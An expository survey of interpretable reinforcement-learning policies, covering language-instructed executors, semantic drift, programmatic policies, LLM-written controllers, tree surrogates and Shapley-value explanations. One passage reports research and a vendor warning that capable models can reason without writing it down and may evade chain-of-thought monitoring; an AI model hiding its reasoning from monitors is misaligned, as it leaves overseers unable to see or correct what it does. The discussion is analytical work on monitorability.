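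A reader of this agent's instructions would know roughly what it was trying to do, but not always what each unit would do next. The executor takes the last five instructions as input, because a unit may still be carrying out an old one. Its win rate fell to 52.9% when it was given only the latest. Hu and colleagues found that the executor sometimes acted without an instruction, partly because some of the human players had done so. The instructor sometimes ordered attacks with units the agent didn't have.

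### Language against other codes

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained their executor by trial and error instead of imitation. It pushed coloured objects around in a simulator and earned a reward when a statement such as "there is a red ball in front of the blue cube" became true. Such rewards are rare at first, so the researchers relabelled failed attempts. If the ball ended up behind the cube, the program stored the attempt under a statement that was now true, and the executor learned from it as a success.

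Jiang and colleagues compared full sentences with three other ways of instructing the executor. One was a one-hot code, which gives each sentence a separate number, so the codes for two sentences that differ by one word have nothing in common. With few instructions, one-hot codes worked as well as language or better. As the number of instructions grew, the executor that used codes quickly got worse, while the one that read sentences improved. But the researchers raised the number from 600 to more than 10,000 by rewording the same instructions. A designer using codes would have no reason to give each paraphrase its own code, so this part of the comparison favours language.

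Another version gave the executor the words without their order. This executor learned faster at first but levelled off at about eight instructions per episode, well below the executor that read full sentences.

The last was a compressed code, which makes a fairer comparison than one-hot codes. A network compressed each sentence into a list of numbers from which it could rebuild the sentence without error, so the code lost no information but no longer kept the words separate. Jiang and colleagues then compared this code with full sentences on two kinds of unfamiliar instruction. One test used a random 30% of the instructions. The other used only instructions with "red" in the first half of the sentence, where the executor had never seen the word in training. The figures are the average numbers of instructions completed per episode:

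| Instruction format | Random split, training | Random split, test | "Red" split, training | "Red" split, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 21.50 | 21.49 | 20.09 | 8.13 |
| Compressed code | 6.26 | 5.78 | 7.54 | 0.76 |
| Random actions | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The executor that read sentences lost no performance on the random split. On the harder split, it kept about 40% of its training performance, while the executor that read the compressed code kept 10%. The sentence-reading executor had learned something about "red" that carried over to a new position in the sentence, though a person who knew the word would have done as well on the harder split as in training.

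A second network then learned to choose instructions from a list of 80 or 240, and the executor took five steps for each one. Together, the two networks solved all three tasks in the first set of arrangement tasks, while an ordinary network solved two. Jiang and colleagues argue that readable instructions also make failures easier to recognise and diagnose, but they didn't measure this in their experiments.

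### Combining learned skills with logic

In both systems, the executor had to learn from examples how words combine. CERLLA, from *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2025), has the rules for combining them built in. The agent moves around a small grid and has to pick up the right object. It first learns nine skills, one for each of the three shapes and six colours an object can have. A large language model then translates an instruction into a logical expression over these skills, such as "red and not ball".

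Each skill is a set of action values for every possible object, including unwanted ones. Arithmetic on these values replaces further training. If $Q_R$ is the skill for red objects and $Q_B$ the skill for balls, then

$$Q_{R \text{ and } B} = \min(Q_R, Q_B), \qquad Q_{R \text{ or } B} = \max(Q_R, Q_B),$$

$$Q_{\text{not } B} = (Q_{\max} + Q_{\min}) - Q_B,$$

where $Q_{\max}$ holds the values when every object is wanted and $Q_{\min}$ the values when none is. Suppose three objects are equally far away, a wanted object is worth 1.5 and an unwanted one −0.5. For "red and not ball", the values are:

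| Object | Red | Ball | Not ball | Red and not ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red key | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Red ball | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Blue key | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The agent goes for the red key, although nobody trained it on that instruction.

The language model, GPT-4, doesn't know which skill is which. It sees only the labels "Symbol_0" to "Symbol_8" and has to find out by trial and error:

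1. Give the model an instruction and up to ten earlier instructions with expressions that worked.
2. Have it propose ten expressions.
3. Run the agent for 100 episodes with each.
4. If an expression succeeds at least 92% of the time, store it as an example for later instructions. If two expressions work for the same instruction, keep the shorter.

On 162 tasks, CERLLA succeeded 92% of the time, as often as an agent that received the correct expression every time. The remaining failures therefore came from the skills and from chance, not from the translation. A network that learned all the tasks directly reached about 80% after 21 million steps. CERLLA needed 600,000 steps, plus 19 million to learn the skills, which Cohen and colleagues included in its total. When they trained it on half the tasks, it did about as well on the other half. The result depends on a capable language model, since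 a version with GPT-3.5 did no better than the network that learned the tasks directly.

The combined policies are only partly interpretable, though Cohen and colleagues call them interpretable because people can inspect the skills they come from. The expression shows which objects the agent will go for, but the skills are neural networks, and nobody can read from them how the agent will get there.

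### Whether the words keep their meaning

CERLLA accepts a translation because it earns reward, but the translation may still be wrong. One of its instructions is to pick up an object that is "not yellow or not a box", which allows everything except yellow boxes. The shorter expression "not box" fails only when every object on the grid is a box. With five objects drawn evenly from the 18 kinds, that would happen in fewer than 1% of episodes. So "not box" could easily pass the test and replace the correct expression, and the agent would then avoid red boxes that the instruction allows.

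When reward also trains the executor, the agents can come to use messages in ways that don't match their ordinary meanings. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) studies this problem, called semantic drift.

Their simplest example is a game with two buttons. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". The executor reads the message and pushes a button, and both earn a reward if the button is red for a triangle or blue for a square. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor sends the right message and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor pushes the button it names. They succeed if both are right or both are wrong, so their chance of success is

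$$J = \theta_I \theta_E + (1 - \theta_I)(1 - \theta_E).$$

A pair that always reverses the words succeeds every time, just like a pair that uses them correctly. Jacob and colleagues proved that training leads to the reversed code whenever $\theta_I + \theta_E$ starts below 1. Suppose the executor starts out fairly reliable, with $\theta_E = 0.7$, but the instructor starts at $\theta_I = 0.2$. The instructor is usually wrong, so the executor gets more reward by disobeying. It learns to disobey before the instructor improves enough for obeying to bring more reward, and "push red" ends up meaning "push blue".

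To counter drift, Jacob and colleagues train one executor on several tasks, with a separate instructor for each. In a second version of the game, the triangle calls for blue and the square for red. If both instructors start at 0.2 on the first game's scale, one instructor's messages are mostly wrong for its game and the other's are mostly right, so their effects on the executor cancel at first. Each instructor also adapts to how the executor already responds to the words, which strengthens their ordinary meanings. Jacob and colleagues proved that drift can't occur in this case if the executor starts above 0.5 and the instructors start at the same value. The proof covers only agents with one adjustable number each.

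They then took the agents from Hu and colleagues' war game and trained them further on winning and losing. Some pairs played only under the original rules. Others shared an executor across three sets of rules, which changed the strength of each unit. To test for drift, the researchers replaced the instructor with one that had only imitated people:

| Executor's training | Win rate with its own instructor | Win rate with the imitating instructor |
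|---|---|---|
| Original rules only | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Three sets of rules | 76.5% | 60.7% |

The executor trained on three sets of rules won more games with the new instructor than the other executor did, but it had also won more with the original instructor, and the two win rates fell by similar amounts. Part of each fall must come from poorer strategy, since the imitating instructor won only 30.3% of games when paired with an imitating executor.

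A more direct test was to order a particular unit and see which one the executor built. Jacob and colleagues added up the probabilities of building the wrong unit across the unit types and got 2.98 for the executor trained on one set of rules and 1.98 for the other. If the sum covers all seven types, the executors built the wrong unit about 43% and 28% of the time. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes from before the extra training. But "swordman" shifted towards "spearman" more than other words did, probably because spearmen are slightly stronger in this game and the misreading helped the agent win.

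Drift is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the instructions, because it isn't visible in the text. The instructor could choose only from 500 sentences written by people, so its instructions still read as normal English. Multitask training reduced drift but didn't eliminate it. A designer can run the same test on any agent of this kind by issuing instructions and recording what the executor does. Training the executor separately also helps. Jiang and colleagues rewarded their executor for making each statement true, regardless of the instructor's goal, so the two could not develop a private code. The drawback is that the executor can't learn from success or failure on the larger task.

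### New combinations of familiar words

An agent may fail to combine words even when they keep their meaning. Weir, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *One-Shot Learning from a Demonstration with Hierarchical Latent Language*, tested this in a grid world similar to Minecraft. The agent watches one demonstration of a new task, describes it in a sentence, and then repeats the task on a different map. An instructor turns the description into subtasks such as "cut wood", and an executor carries them out.

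On a random selection of unseen tasks, this agent completed 68.4%, compared with 25.2% for an agent that used no language. Most of the benefit came from the description, since an agent that wrote a description but no instructions completed 65.1%. The researchers could also find where the agent went wrong by correcting its text. It completed 82.1% of the tasks when given the correct description and 97.2% when given the correct instructions. Errors in describing the task therefore accounted for about 14 percentage points of the failures, errors in planning for 15, and errors in execution for only 3. A designer can see from this that the executor needs little work, which would be hard to learn from a single network.

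Other tests required systematic generalisation, meaning that the agent had to apply a rule to a combination left out of its training. For example, it learned to lay wood flooring and to build shrines from wood and iron, and then had to lay iron flooring. The last two actions choose the structure and the material, and the action for iron is always the same. These are the completion rates when the researchers supplied part of the text:

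| Text supplied | Random selection | New combinations | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct description | 82.1% | 8.0% | 60.9% |
| Correct instructions | 97.2% | 15.6% | 96.6% |

The agent handled longer tasks well but not new combinations. The executor usually failed to carry out even a correct instruction, because it hadn't learned that "iron" means the same thing in different phrases. Weir and colleagues conclude that instructions in language did not meaningfully improve generalisation to new combinations.

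A network can therefore read compositional sentences without treating them compositionally. Jiang and colleagues' executor partly succeeded in doing so with the word "red". CERLLA is more reliable because its minimum and maximum rules apply to any pair of skills, but it works only for tasks that a designer can express as logical combinations of goals, such as "red and not ball". An instruction like "slow down until the lane is free" doesn't fit easily because it describes a sequence.

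### Acting through text and writing text alongside

In all these agents, one component passes text to another, but how much the text controls the action varies. CERLLA's combined skill depends entirely on the expression, so changing "red" to "blue" changes the agent's target. Hu and colleagues' executor also sees the game and can ignore an instruction. A designer can test how much such an executor relies on the text by scrambling the instructions. Jacob and colleagues' multitask executor clearly relied on it. Under a new set of rules, its win rate was 33.2% with random instructions, compared with 88.3% with an instructor trained for those rules.

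A large language model that writes out its reasoning before acting may look similar. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they can monitor it for signs of bad behaviour. But the same network writes the reasoning and chooses the action, and it can do some of its reasoning without writing it down. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps as their basic language modelling improves, and that reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. These two abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the results suggest that more capable models will be harder to monitor. OpenAI warned in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that such models could evade this monitoring under adversarial conditions. According to eWeek's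 *GPT-6 Astra*, the overview also describes a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with GPT-5.6.

A designer can use a language model as the instructor and pass only its instruction to the executor. Suppose the highway car's instructor writes, "The car ahead is close, so I should slow down", and passes on "slow down". If the executor still gives those words their ordinary meaning, they are good evidence of what the car will do. The stated reason is much weaker evidence of why it will slow down, because an instructor that had learned to brake under a grey sky could write the same sentence.

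## Policies written as programs

Programs are compositional like language, since people build large ones from small parts, but they are also exact. A computer carries out a command the same way every time, whereas an instruction such as "slow down" can change its meaning as an executor learns. Programs can also contain loops, which repeat steps while a condition holds, and subroutines, which name a group of steps so that other parts of the program can reuse them. A decision tree has no loops, and it has to repeat the same tests on every branch that needs them. INTERPRETER's Python programs were trees in this sense, with neither loops nor subroutines.

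In their survey *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) emphasise that code is executable and inspectable. A computer can run it and check the outcome, and people can examine the steps in between when something goes wrong. Designers can therefore test a policy with the same tools they use for any other software.

### A small language for the highway car

Early work in this field mostly used domain-specific languages, which are small programming languages designed for one kind of task. The grammar of such a language lists everything that a program may contain. A grammar for the highway car could be:

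```
routine   := def name(): statement
statement := action | name() | statement; statement
             | if test: statement else: statement
             | while test: statement
test      := gap < number | speed > number | left_free
             | not test | test and test
action    := keep_going() | brake() | move_left()
```

Each entry gives the permitted forms of one part, with vertical bars between the alternatives. By writing the grammar, the designer decides what the policy can depend on. No program in this language can brake because the sky is grey. Here is one policy for the car:

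```
def drive():                  # starts again whenever it ends
    if gap < 40: overtake()
    else: keep_going()

def overtake():
    while not left_free: follow()
    move_left()

def follow():
    if speed > 20: brake()
    else: keep_going()
```

At a gap of 25 m and a speed of 28 m/s, with the left lane blocked, `drive` calls `overtake`, which calls `follow`, and the car brakes. The highway tree also brakes. If the car in front then speeds away and the gap opens to 60 m while the left lane stays blocked, the tree would let the car keep going, because it checks the gap again at every step. The program would keep braking until the car slowed to 20 m/s, because it is still inside its loop. A loop lets an agent commit to a plan, but to predict the car's next action, a reader has to know which line the program has reached as well as what the car observes.

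A designer might try to fix this by changing the loop to `while gap < 40 and not left_free`. That would be worse, because the loop would end when the gap opened, and the next line would move the car into an occupied lane. A unit test, which runs a piece of code on a chosen case and checks the result, would catch the mistake. The test would set the gap to 25 m and then to 60 m, keep the left lane blocked, and fail if the car moved left.

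### Searching near a neural teacher

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, looked for programs that could drive a simulated racing car. Small edits to a program can change its return abruptly, so searching by return alone worked badly. They trained a neural teacher first and then searched for a program $e$ whose actions were close to those of the teacher $e_N$, by minimising

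$$\sum_{h \in H} \lVert e(h) - e_N(h) \rVert,$$

where each $h$ is a history of sensor readings. The search goes as follows:

1. Drive a lap with the teacher and record its actions.
2. Find several programs that imitate these actions, and start from the one with the highest return.
3. Drive a lap with the current program, and record what the teacher would have done at each point.
4. List programs with a similar structure, tune the constants in each, and keep the one closest to the teacher.
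5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the return stops improving.

Step 3 is the idea behind DAgger. The designers also supplied a sketch, a narrower grammar for the task. It required the program to choose between PID controllers, standard formulas that correct an error based on its current size, its recent sum and its rate of change. Without the sketch, or without step 3, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish the race.

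One of the acceleration policies that the search found is, in plainer notation:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line: target = 0.44
else:                                          target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97  × (target − engine speed now)
             + 0.01  × (sum of the last five such differences)
             + 48.79 × (engine speed one step ago − engine speed now)
```

At a steady engine speed of 0.42, the formula gives 0.08 on the centre line and −0.08 elsewhere. The edges of the track are at −1 and 1, so on a road 10 m wide the higher target applies only within 5 mm of the centre line. This narrow range may explain why programs without if-statements were only 0.04 seconds slower per lap on the easier of two tracks, though they were six seconds slower on the harder one.

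The network was faster than the program, with laps of 54 seconds against 62 on the easier track and 110 against 159 on the harder one. But the program finished on all four tracks that neither had seen in training, while the network crashed on every one. With readings from two important sensors blocked half the time, the program drove 1,976 m on the easier track before crashing and the network drove 21 m. Verma and colleagues credit the sketch for this robustness. The program's lower speed probably helped as well, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

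They also proved that if the engine speed barely changes over six readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) later combined DAgger with a simpler search and found programs for pendulum control that performed almost as well as their teachers.

### Searching a learned space of programs

Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, used neither the teacher nor the sketch. Their agent, Karel, moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. It has five actions and five yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether the square in front is clear. The language for its programs includes if-statements and loops.

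They first tried training a network to write programs one symbol at a time, using only the reward. It mostly wrote long lists of actions. They suggest this happened because actions earn reward immediately, so training did little to make the network try the symbols that make up a loop.

Their own method, LEAPS, has two stages. In the first, it generates 50,000 random programs and uses 35,000 of them to train two networks, one that turns a program into a list of numbers and one that turns the list back into a program. The training also pushes programs that behave alike toward similar numbers, even if they are written differently, such as "repeat twice: move" and "move, move". In the second stage, LEAPS samples lists of numbers, decodes them into programs, runs the programs on the task, and samples more lists near the most successful ones.

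These are the average returns, where 1 is the maximum. One network saw the whole grid, and the other received the same perceptions as LEAPS:

| Task | LEAPS | Network, whole grid | Network, same perceptions | VIPER's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Visit four corners | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Top off markers | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Solve a maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
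| Clean a house | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Harvest every square | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

The stairs task shows the value of a loop most clearly, because the agent only has to repeat four steps until it reaches the goal. The differences on the four-corners task mean little, since most of the standard deviations are around 0.4. On the harvesting task, the network that saw the whole grid earned twice as much reward as LEAPS. A program that solves this task is longer and more complex than most of the random programs, so LEAPS was unlikely to find it.

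Trivedi and colleagues then ran the stairs and maze programs on grids of 100 by 100 squares, up from 12 by 12 and 8 by 8. The programs still earned 1.00, while the tree and both networks earned 0.10 or less. A loop that runs until the agent reaches the goal works on a grid of any size. This is good evidence for loops, though both tasks suit them particularly well.

A language without loops limits which policies any search can find. *DiPRL* (2026) learns strong policies in a language with only if-else statements, but acknowledges that these readable programs may be suboptimal if the task needs a loop. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) trains a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to write programs for a grid world. These programs are competitive with those found by an earlier search method and take much less experience to learn.

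### Language models that write the code

All these methods require someone to design a language small enough to search. Large language models can write ordinary Python, and they have learned from human code what a sensible program looks like. *Code as Policies* (2022), from a robotics team at Google, used this ability to control robots. The prompt contains a few commands in English, each followed by code that carries it out. The model receives a new command and writes the code for it, calling functions that detect objects or move the robot. If the code calls a function that doesn't exist, the model writes that function too, along with any missing functions that it calls.

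For the highway car, the model might turn the command "overtake the lorry when it's safe" into a short program that calls `is_safe_to_pass(lorry)`. The model would then have to define "safe" in terms of gaps and speeds, and a designer could check that definition. But the function that finds the lorry in a camera image would probably still be a neural network.

The researchers tested this kind of code-writing on RoboCodeGen, a set of 37 tasks that require spatial reasoning and nested functions. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) argues that physical grounding is the central bottleneck, because code uses discrete symbols while a robot has to handle continuous motion, contact and calibration.

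*Code as Policies* wrote programs to carry out commands and did not search for the highest return. Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, added such a search. Language models are good at proposing the structure of a controller but bad at choosing precise constants, so a good structure may fail because of one poor number. Their method separates the two jobs:

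1. Show the language model two of the best programs so far and ask for a better one.
2. Replace every number in the new program with an adjustable parameter.
3. Tune the parameters over 100 rounds of simulation with an optimiser that needs no gradients.
4. Store the best programs and return to step 1.

They compared this with an earlier version in which the language model chose the numbers as well. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, so the maximum return was 1,000:

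| Task | Model chooses the numbers | Optimiser tunes them |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pendulum | 533 | 591 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 575 | 755 |
| Run on two legs | 159 | 252 |
| Walk on four legs | 62 | 181 |
| Walk backwards on four legs (Unitree A1) | 34 | 153 |

Tuning helped most on the four-legged robots, roughly tripling one return and more than quadrupling the other. Bosio and colleagues also report reaching a given return in less than a tenth of the search steps. That figure covers only calls to the language model, and each new program also goes through 100 rounds of simulation. They ran the simulations on other processors while the language model was writing programs, so the extra work didn't lengthen the search. They give no returns for neural policies on these tasks. The rewards for walking and running reach their maximum only at 10 m/s, and the fastest program averaged 2.5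 m/s.

Their program for catching the ball shows why readable code still needs careful reading. One line checks whether the distance between two values is greater than −12.071. A distance is never negative, so this condition is always true, as is a similar one a few lines later. The variable names, which the language model chose, are also wrong. The program puts three of its eight inputs in "ball_pos" and five in "cup_pos", although the ball and the cup move in a plane and each have only two coordinates. Without the two conditions that are always true, the policy consists of two weighted differences and a constant. A careful reader can discover all this because the code is exact, but someone who trusted the names would misunderstand how the agent catches the ball.

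Other work fits the constants to human demonstrations. *Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026) does this after generated code has set the policy's structure, and then continues training with reinforcement learning. This approach resembles Zhu's structured policies. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use code so that agents can read one another's policies. A language model reads the other agents' code, writes a policy in response, and revises it using the return and unit test results. The method solved several simple coordination games and a grid-world task in which agents gather food together.

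### A rule for scheduling jobs

*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) applies programmatic policies to a common factory scheduling problem. A workshop has several jobs, each of which must pass through the machines in a fixed order. Each machine can handle only one operation at a time, and the aim is to finish the last operation as early as possible. Factories often use simple priority rules, such as starting the shortest operation first. The paper's method, ProRL, learns a program that chooses among five of these rules as work proceeds.

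In its language, a program is either a priority rule or an if-else statement containing two smaller programs. Each condition compares a weighted sum of five features with zero. ProRL changes the structure at random, tunes the weights of each new version, and keeps the best program. It needs neither a teacher nor a language model. One program it learned was:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0:
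    take the job with the most work remaining
else if −1.11 − 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO − 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0:
    take the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    take the job with the shortest next operation
```

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. The other three features measure unevenness on a scale from 0 to 1. LD measures it in the loads on the machines, JD in the time left on each job, and ST in the lengths of the remaining operations.

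Suppose half the machines and 30% of the operations are available, with LD at 0.5, JD at 0.4 and ST at 0.9. The first sum is −0.66 and the second is 0.53, so the workshop takes the job with the fewest operations left. If ST were 0.5, the first sum would be 0.08, and the workshop would take the job with the most work left. Hu, Zhang and Baier explain that when operations vary widely in length, prioritizing the biggest jobs can tie up machines with long operations.

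The feature names are less helpful than the formula. The paper calls LD "machine load balance", although LD is 0 when the loads are perfectly balanced. LD has a positive weight, so uneven loads make the first rule more likely. When the researchers had ChatGPT-4.1 explain the program, its summary linked the first rule to balanced resources, which is backwards if "resources" means machines. A factory operator could easily make the same mistake.

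The researchers measured how much longer each schedule took than the best one known. The table gives averages for four of their 16 main groups of problems. The second column is a network that chooses among the same five rules from the same features. GM is a neural method that generates and improves complete schedules, shown in its stronger version, and the solver is a conventional optimisation program with an hour for each problem:

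| Jobs × machines | Network choosing rules | ProRL | GM | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| 30 × 20 | 20.8% | 14.9% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| 50 × 20 | 16.7% | 7.1% | 7.6% | 2.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.1% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

ProRL did better than the rule-choosing network in all 16 groups. Hu, Zhang and Baier attribute this to the reward, which arrives only when the whole schedule is complete. Training the network requires estimating how much each of its many choices contributed to that reward, whereas ProRL only compares finished schedules. GM did better than ProRL in 12 of the 16 groups, and ProRL did better in the other four, which all had at least 50 jobs per problem.

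ProRL trained a separate program for each problem, with 10,000 practice schedules on that same problem, so its scores don't show whether a rule learned from this week's jobs would work on next week's. If a factory already knows all its jobs and can wait an hour, the solver produces a better schedule in every group except the largest. The main reason to prefer ProRL would then be that operators can understand and edit its rules. Hu, Zhang and Baier did not test this with people and leave it to future work.

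### When a program stops being readable

Researchers have no agreed limit on the size of a readable program. Verma and colleagues allowed up to five nested if-statements, and when two programs had lap times within a second, they chose the one with fewer if-statements. The random programs used to train LEAPS had at most 44 symbols and averaged 18. ProRL allows up to four levels and 85 symbols, and Bosio and colleagues' best programs all had fewer than 35 lines. None of these numbers comes from testing how large a program can get before readers begin to make mistakes.

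The number of lines can also be misleading. Bosio and colleagues' program for the first four-legged robot is short, but it contains three lists of twelve joint commands. A reader can see which list the robot will use, but can't tell from the 36 unexplained numbers how it will move.

The scheduling program is six lines long and has twelve weights. Anyone with a calculator can follow one of its decisions, but it's already hard to picture all the situations in which each rule applies. If the symbol limit allowed a full program with four levels of conditions, it would have 15 conditions and 90 weights. Nobody could keep all of that in mind as a whole, even though each decision would still take only four sums.

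People can probably understand a whole program if it has only a few conditions, each about one or two quantities they know. If the program is more complex, a designer should expect people to follow only individual decisions. Loops and subroutines can make a program short enough to understand as a whole, provided that the subroutines have accurate names and the reader can tell when each loop ends.

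## The case for keeping the network and explaining it afterwards

If people can follow only individual decisions of a large program or tree, replacing the network with one helps a designer less than calling it "readable" suggests. Sceptics of replacement would rather keep the best available policy and work on explaining it. Rudin objected that any such explanation is sometimes wrong, but replacing the network also has drawbacks.

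### Large trees and small networks

Lipton argued that decision trees, rule lists and linear models are not inherently interpretable, since a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact network. Bastani and colleagues' tree for the half-cheetah robot had 9,757 nodes, whereas a network for the highway car with only two hidden units would have 17 adjustable numbers. Each unit is either on or off, so the network has at most four modes of behaviour, each a set of simple weighted sums. The two policies do very different jobs, so the comparison shows only that a policy's form doesn't determine whether people can read it.

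Even a large tree can reach a single decision in a few steps, so Lipton's objection is strongest for someone who needs to understand the whole policy. A designer can answer it by limiting the tree's size, but a small tree may perform worse. Lipton warned against giving up predictive power too easily, because a transparent model might win doctors' trust sooner but hold back the longer-term goal of better health care.

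### A tree of the next few steps

Someone who has to approve an agent's actions may not need its whole policy. They need to know what the agent is about to do and what it will probably do next. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, build a tree for this purpose. Each node is an action that the agent may take in the future, whereas the nodes of a decision tree policy are tests on the present state. The method needs a simulator and works as follows:

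1. Make many simulated copies of the present situation, and take the network's chosen action in all of them.
2. Look up the network's next action in each copy.
3. Group the copies by action, starting with the most common one. Add branches until the estimated loss from ignoring the remaining actions is small enough, or until the tree reaches its limit on branches. Move any leftover copies to the branch that costs them least.
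4. Label each branch with its probability and expected return, advance its copies by one step, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose the highway car is 25 m behind another car at 28 m/s with the left lane blocked, and the network brakes. After one second, it brakes again in 700 of 1,000 copies, moves left in 260 and keeps going in 40. A person would see "brake" followed by "brake again, 70%", "move left, 26%" and "keep going, 4%".

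The designer can also keep the agent to the tree by letting the network choose only among the actions on the next branches. This answers Rudin well, because the agent then can't take an action that the tree left out. The restriction lowers the return, but not necessarily by much. In one task, a network chose the order in which cities started vaccinating during an epidemic. It scored −149.8, and the version restricted to the tree scored −152.2, a loss of 1.6%. LIME, a common method that fits a simple linear model around a single state, lost 23.0%. In a grid world, the tree lost nothing when every move succeeded, 4.4% when moves succeeded 90% of the time, and 8.0% when they succeeded 70% of the time. The method therefore suits tasks with little randomness.

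The vaccination tree showed that the network prioritized cities where more people could still catch the disease over the most heavily infected ones, which gave the vaccine time to work. Another tree described an agent that defends a computer network and makes recommendations to a human analyst. The agent mostly scanned one part of that computer network and cleaned a workstation only after detecting malware. An analyst could use this description, but Mern and colleagues didn't test the trees with people.

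The trees are weakest on unlikely futures. In the vaccination task, the program stopped extending any branch with fewer than 250 of the 2,000 copies. With the same minimum, the highway tree would stop at "keep going", which has only 40 copies, even though a crash may be most likely after that action. Running more simulations would help, as long as the simulator is accurate. If the simulated drivers always make room for the car, the tree will show safe lane changes that real traffic would not allow.

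### Shapley values

Another way to explain a decision is to divide the credit for it among the features. The usual method comes from game theory, where Shapley proposed a way to share a team's winnings among its players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the winnings rise when that player joins, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. For feature $i$ out of $n$ features, it is

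$$\phi_i = \sum_{C} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\right].$$

The sum runs over every group $C$ of the other features, and $v(C)$ is the policy's output when only the features in $C$ are known. Suppose the highway car's network gives these probabilities of braking:

| What is known | Probability of braking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 |
| The gap is 25 m | 0.6 |
| The speed is 28 m/s | 0.3 |
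| Both | 0.9 |

Adding the gap raises the probability by 0.4 if it comes first and by 0.6 if it comes after the speed, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The speed adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.7, which is the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

A network needs a complete state as input, so someone has to decide what $v$ means when features are missing. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, found earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning incorrect or incomplete. Later work took from them a definition in which $v$ is the policy's average output over the states that the agent visits and that match the known features.

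This avoids impossible states, but it can give credit to a feature that the network ignores. Suppose the state includes the colour of the sky, and traffic is heavier on grey days. A car whose network ignores the sky will still brake more often when it is grey, so the sky gets part of the credit for the braking. A designer checking for the grey-sky fault could wrongly conclude that the car has it.

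Shapley values also don't give a rule. Nobody can tell from the value of 0.5 how long the gap must be before the car stops braking.

### SILVER and ReShap

SILVER, introduced by Li, Siddique and Cao in 2025, uses Shapley values to find such a rule for tasks with two actions. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, and Road Runner, which has 18. Their version works as follows:

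1. Record 1,000 games played by the trained network, and compress the images into 16 features.
2. Calculate the Shapley values of all 16 features in each state.
3. Sort the states into as many clusters as there are actions, putting states with similar Shapley values together.
4. For each pair of clusters, find the state closest to the boundary between them.
5. Look up the network's action in each of these boundary states.
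6. Fit a small decision tree or a regression to the results.

The original SILVER guessed the actions in step 5 from the clusters. Nine actions make 36 pairs, so 1,000 games of Ms. Pac-Man yield only 36 examples. The network also isn't necessarily close to changing its action in a state halfway between two clusters.

Fidelity was a poor guide to how well the copies played. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression chose the same action as its teacher in 82.9% of states but scored poorly. In Road Runner, a tree matched its teacher only 54.7% of the time but outscored it.

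*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the boundary states and fits the surrogate to every state and action in the recorded games. The Shapley values then describe which features matter but don't affect the surrogate, which is produced by ordinary behaviour cloning. In Ms. Pac-Man, the trees matched the returns of two networks almost exactly. A third network had learned to take the same action throughout, so its tree had a single leaf. Any surrogate would match such a network perfectly, so Qian and colleagues rightly call the result uninformative about their method. The tree would still be very useful to a designer, because its single leaf shows at a glance that training failed.

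On LunarLander, two surrogates for the same network gave these results:

| Surrogate | Same action as the network | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure, which makes sense if the surrogate is going to land the spacecraft. But a surrogate that gets twice the network's return is a bad explanation of the network. The network evidently makes mistakes that reduce its return and that the regression doesn't make, so someone who read the regression to find out why the network lands badly wouldn't find those mistakes there.

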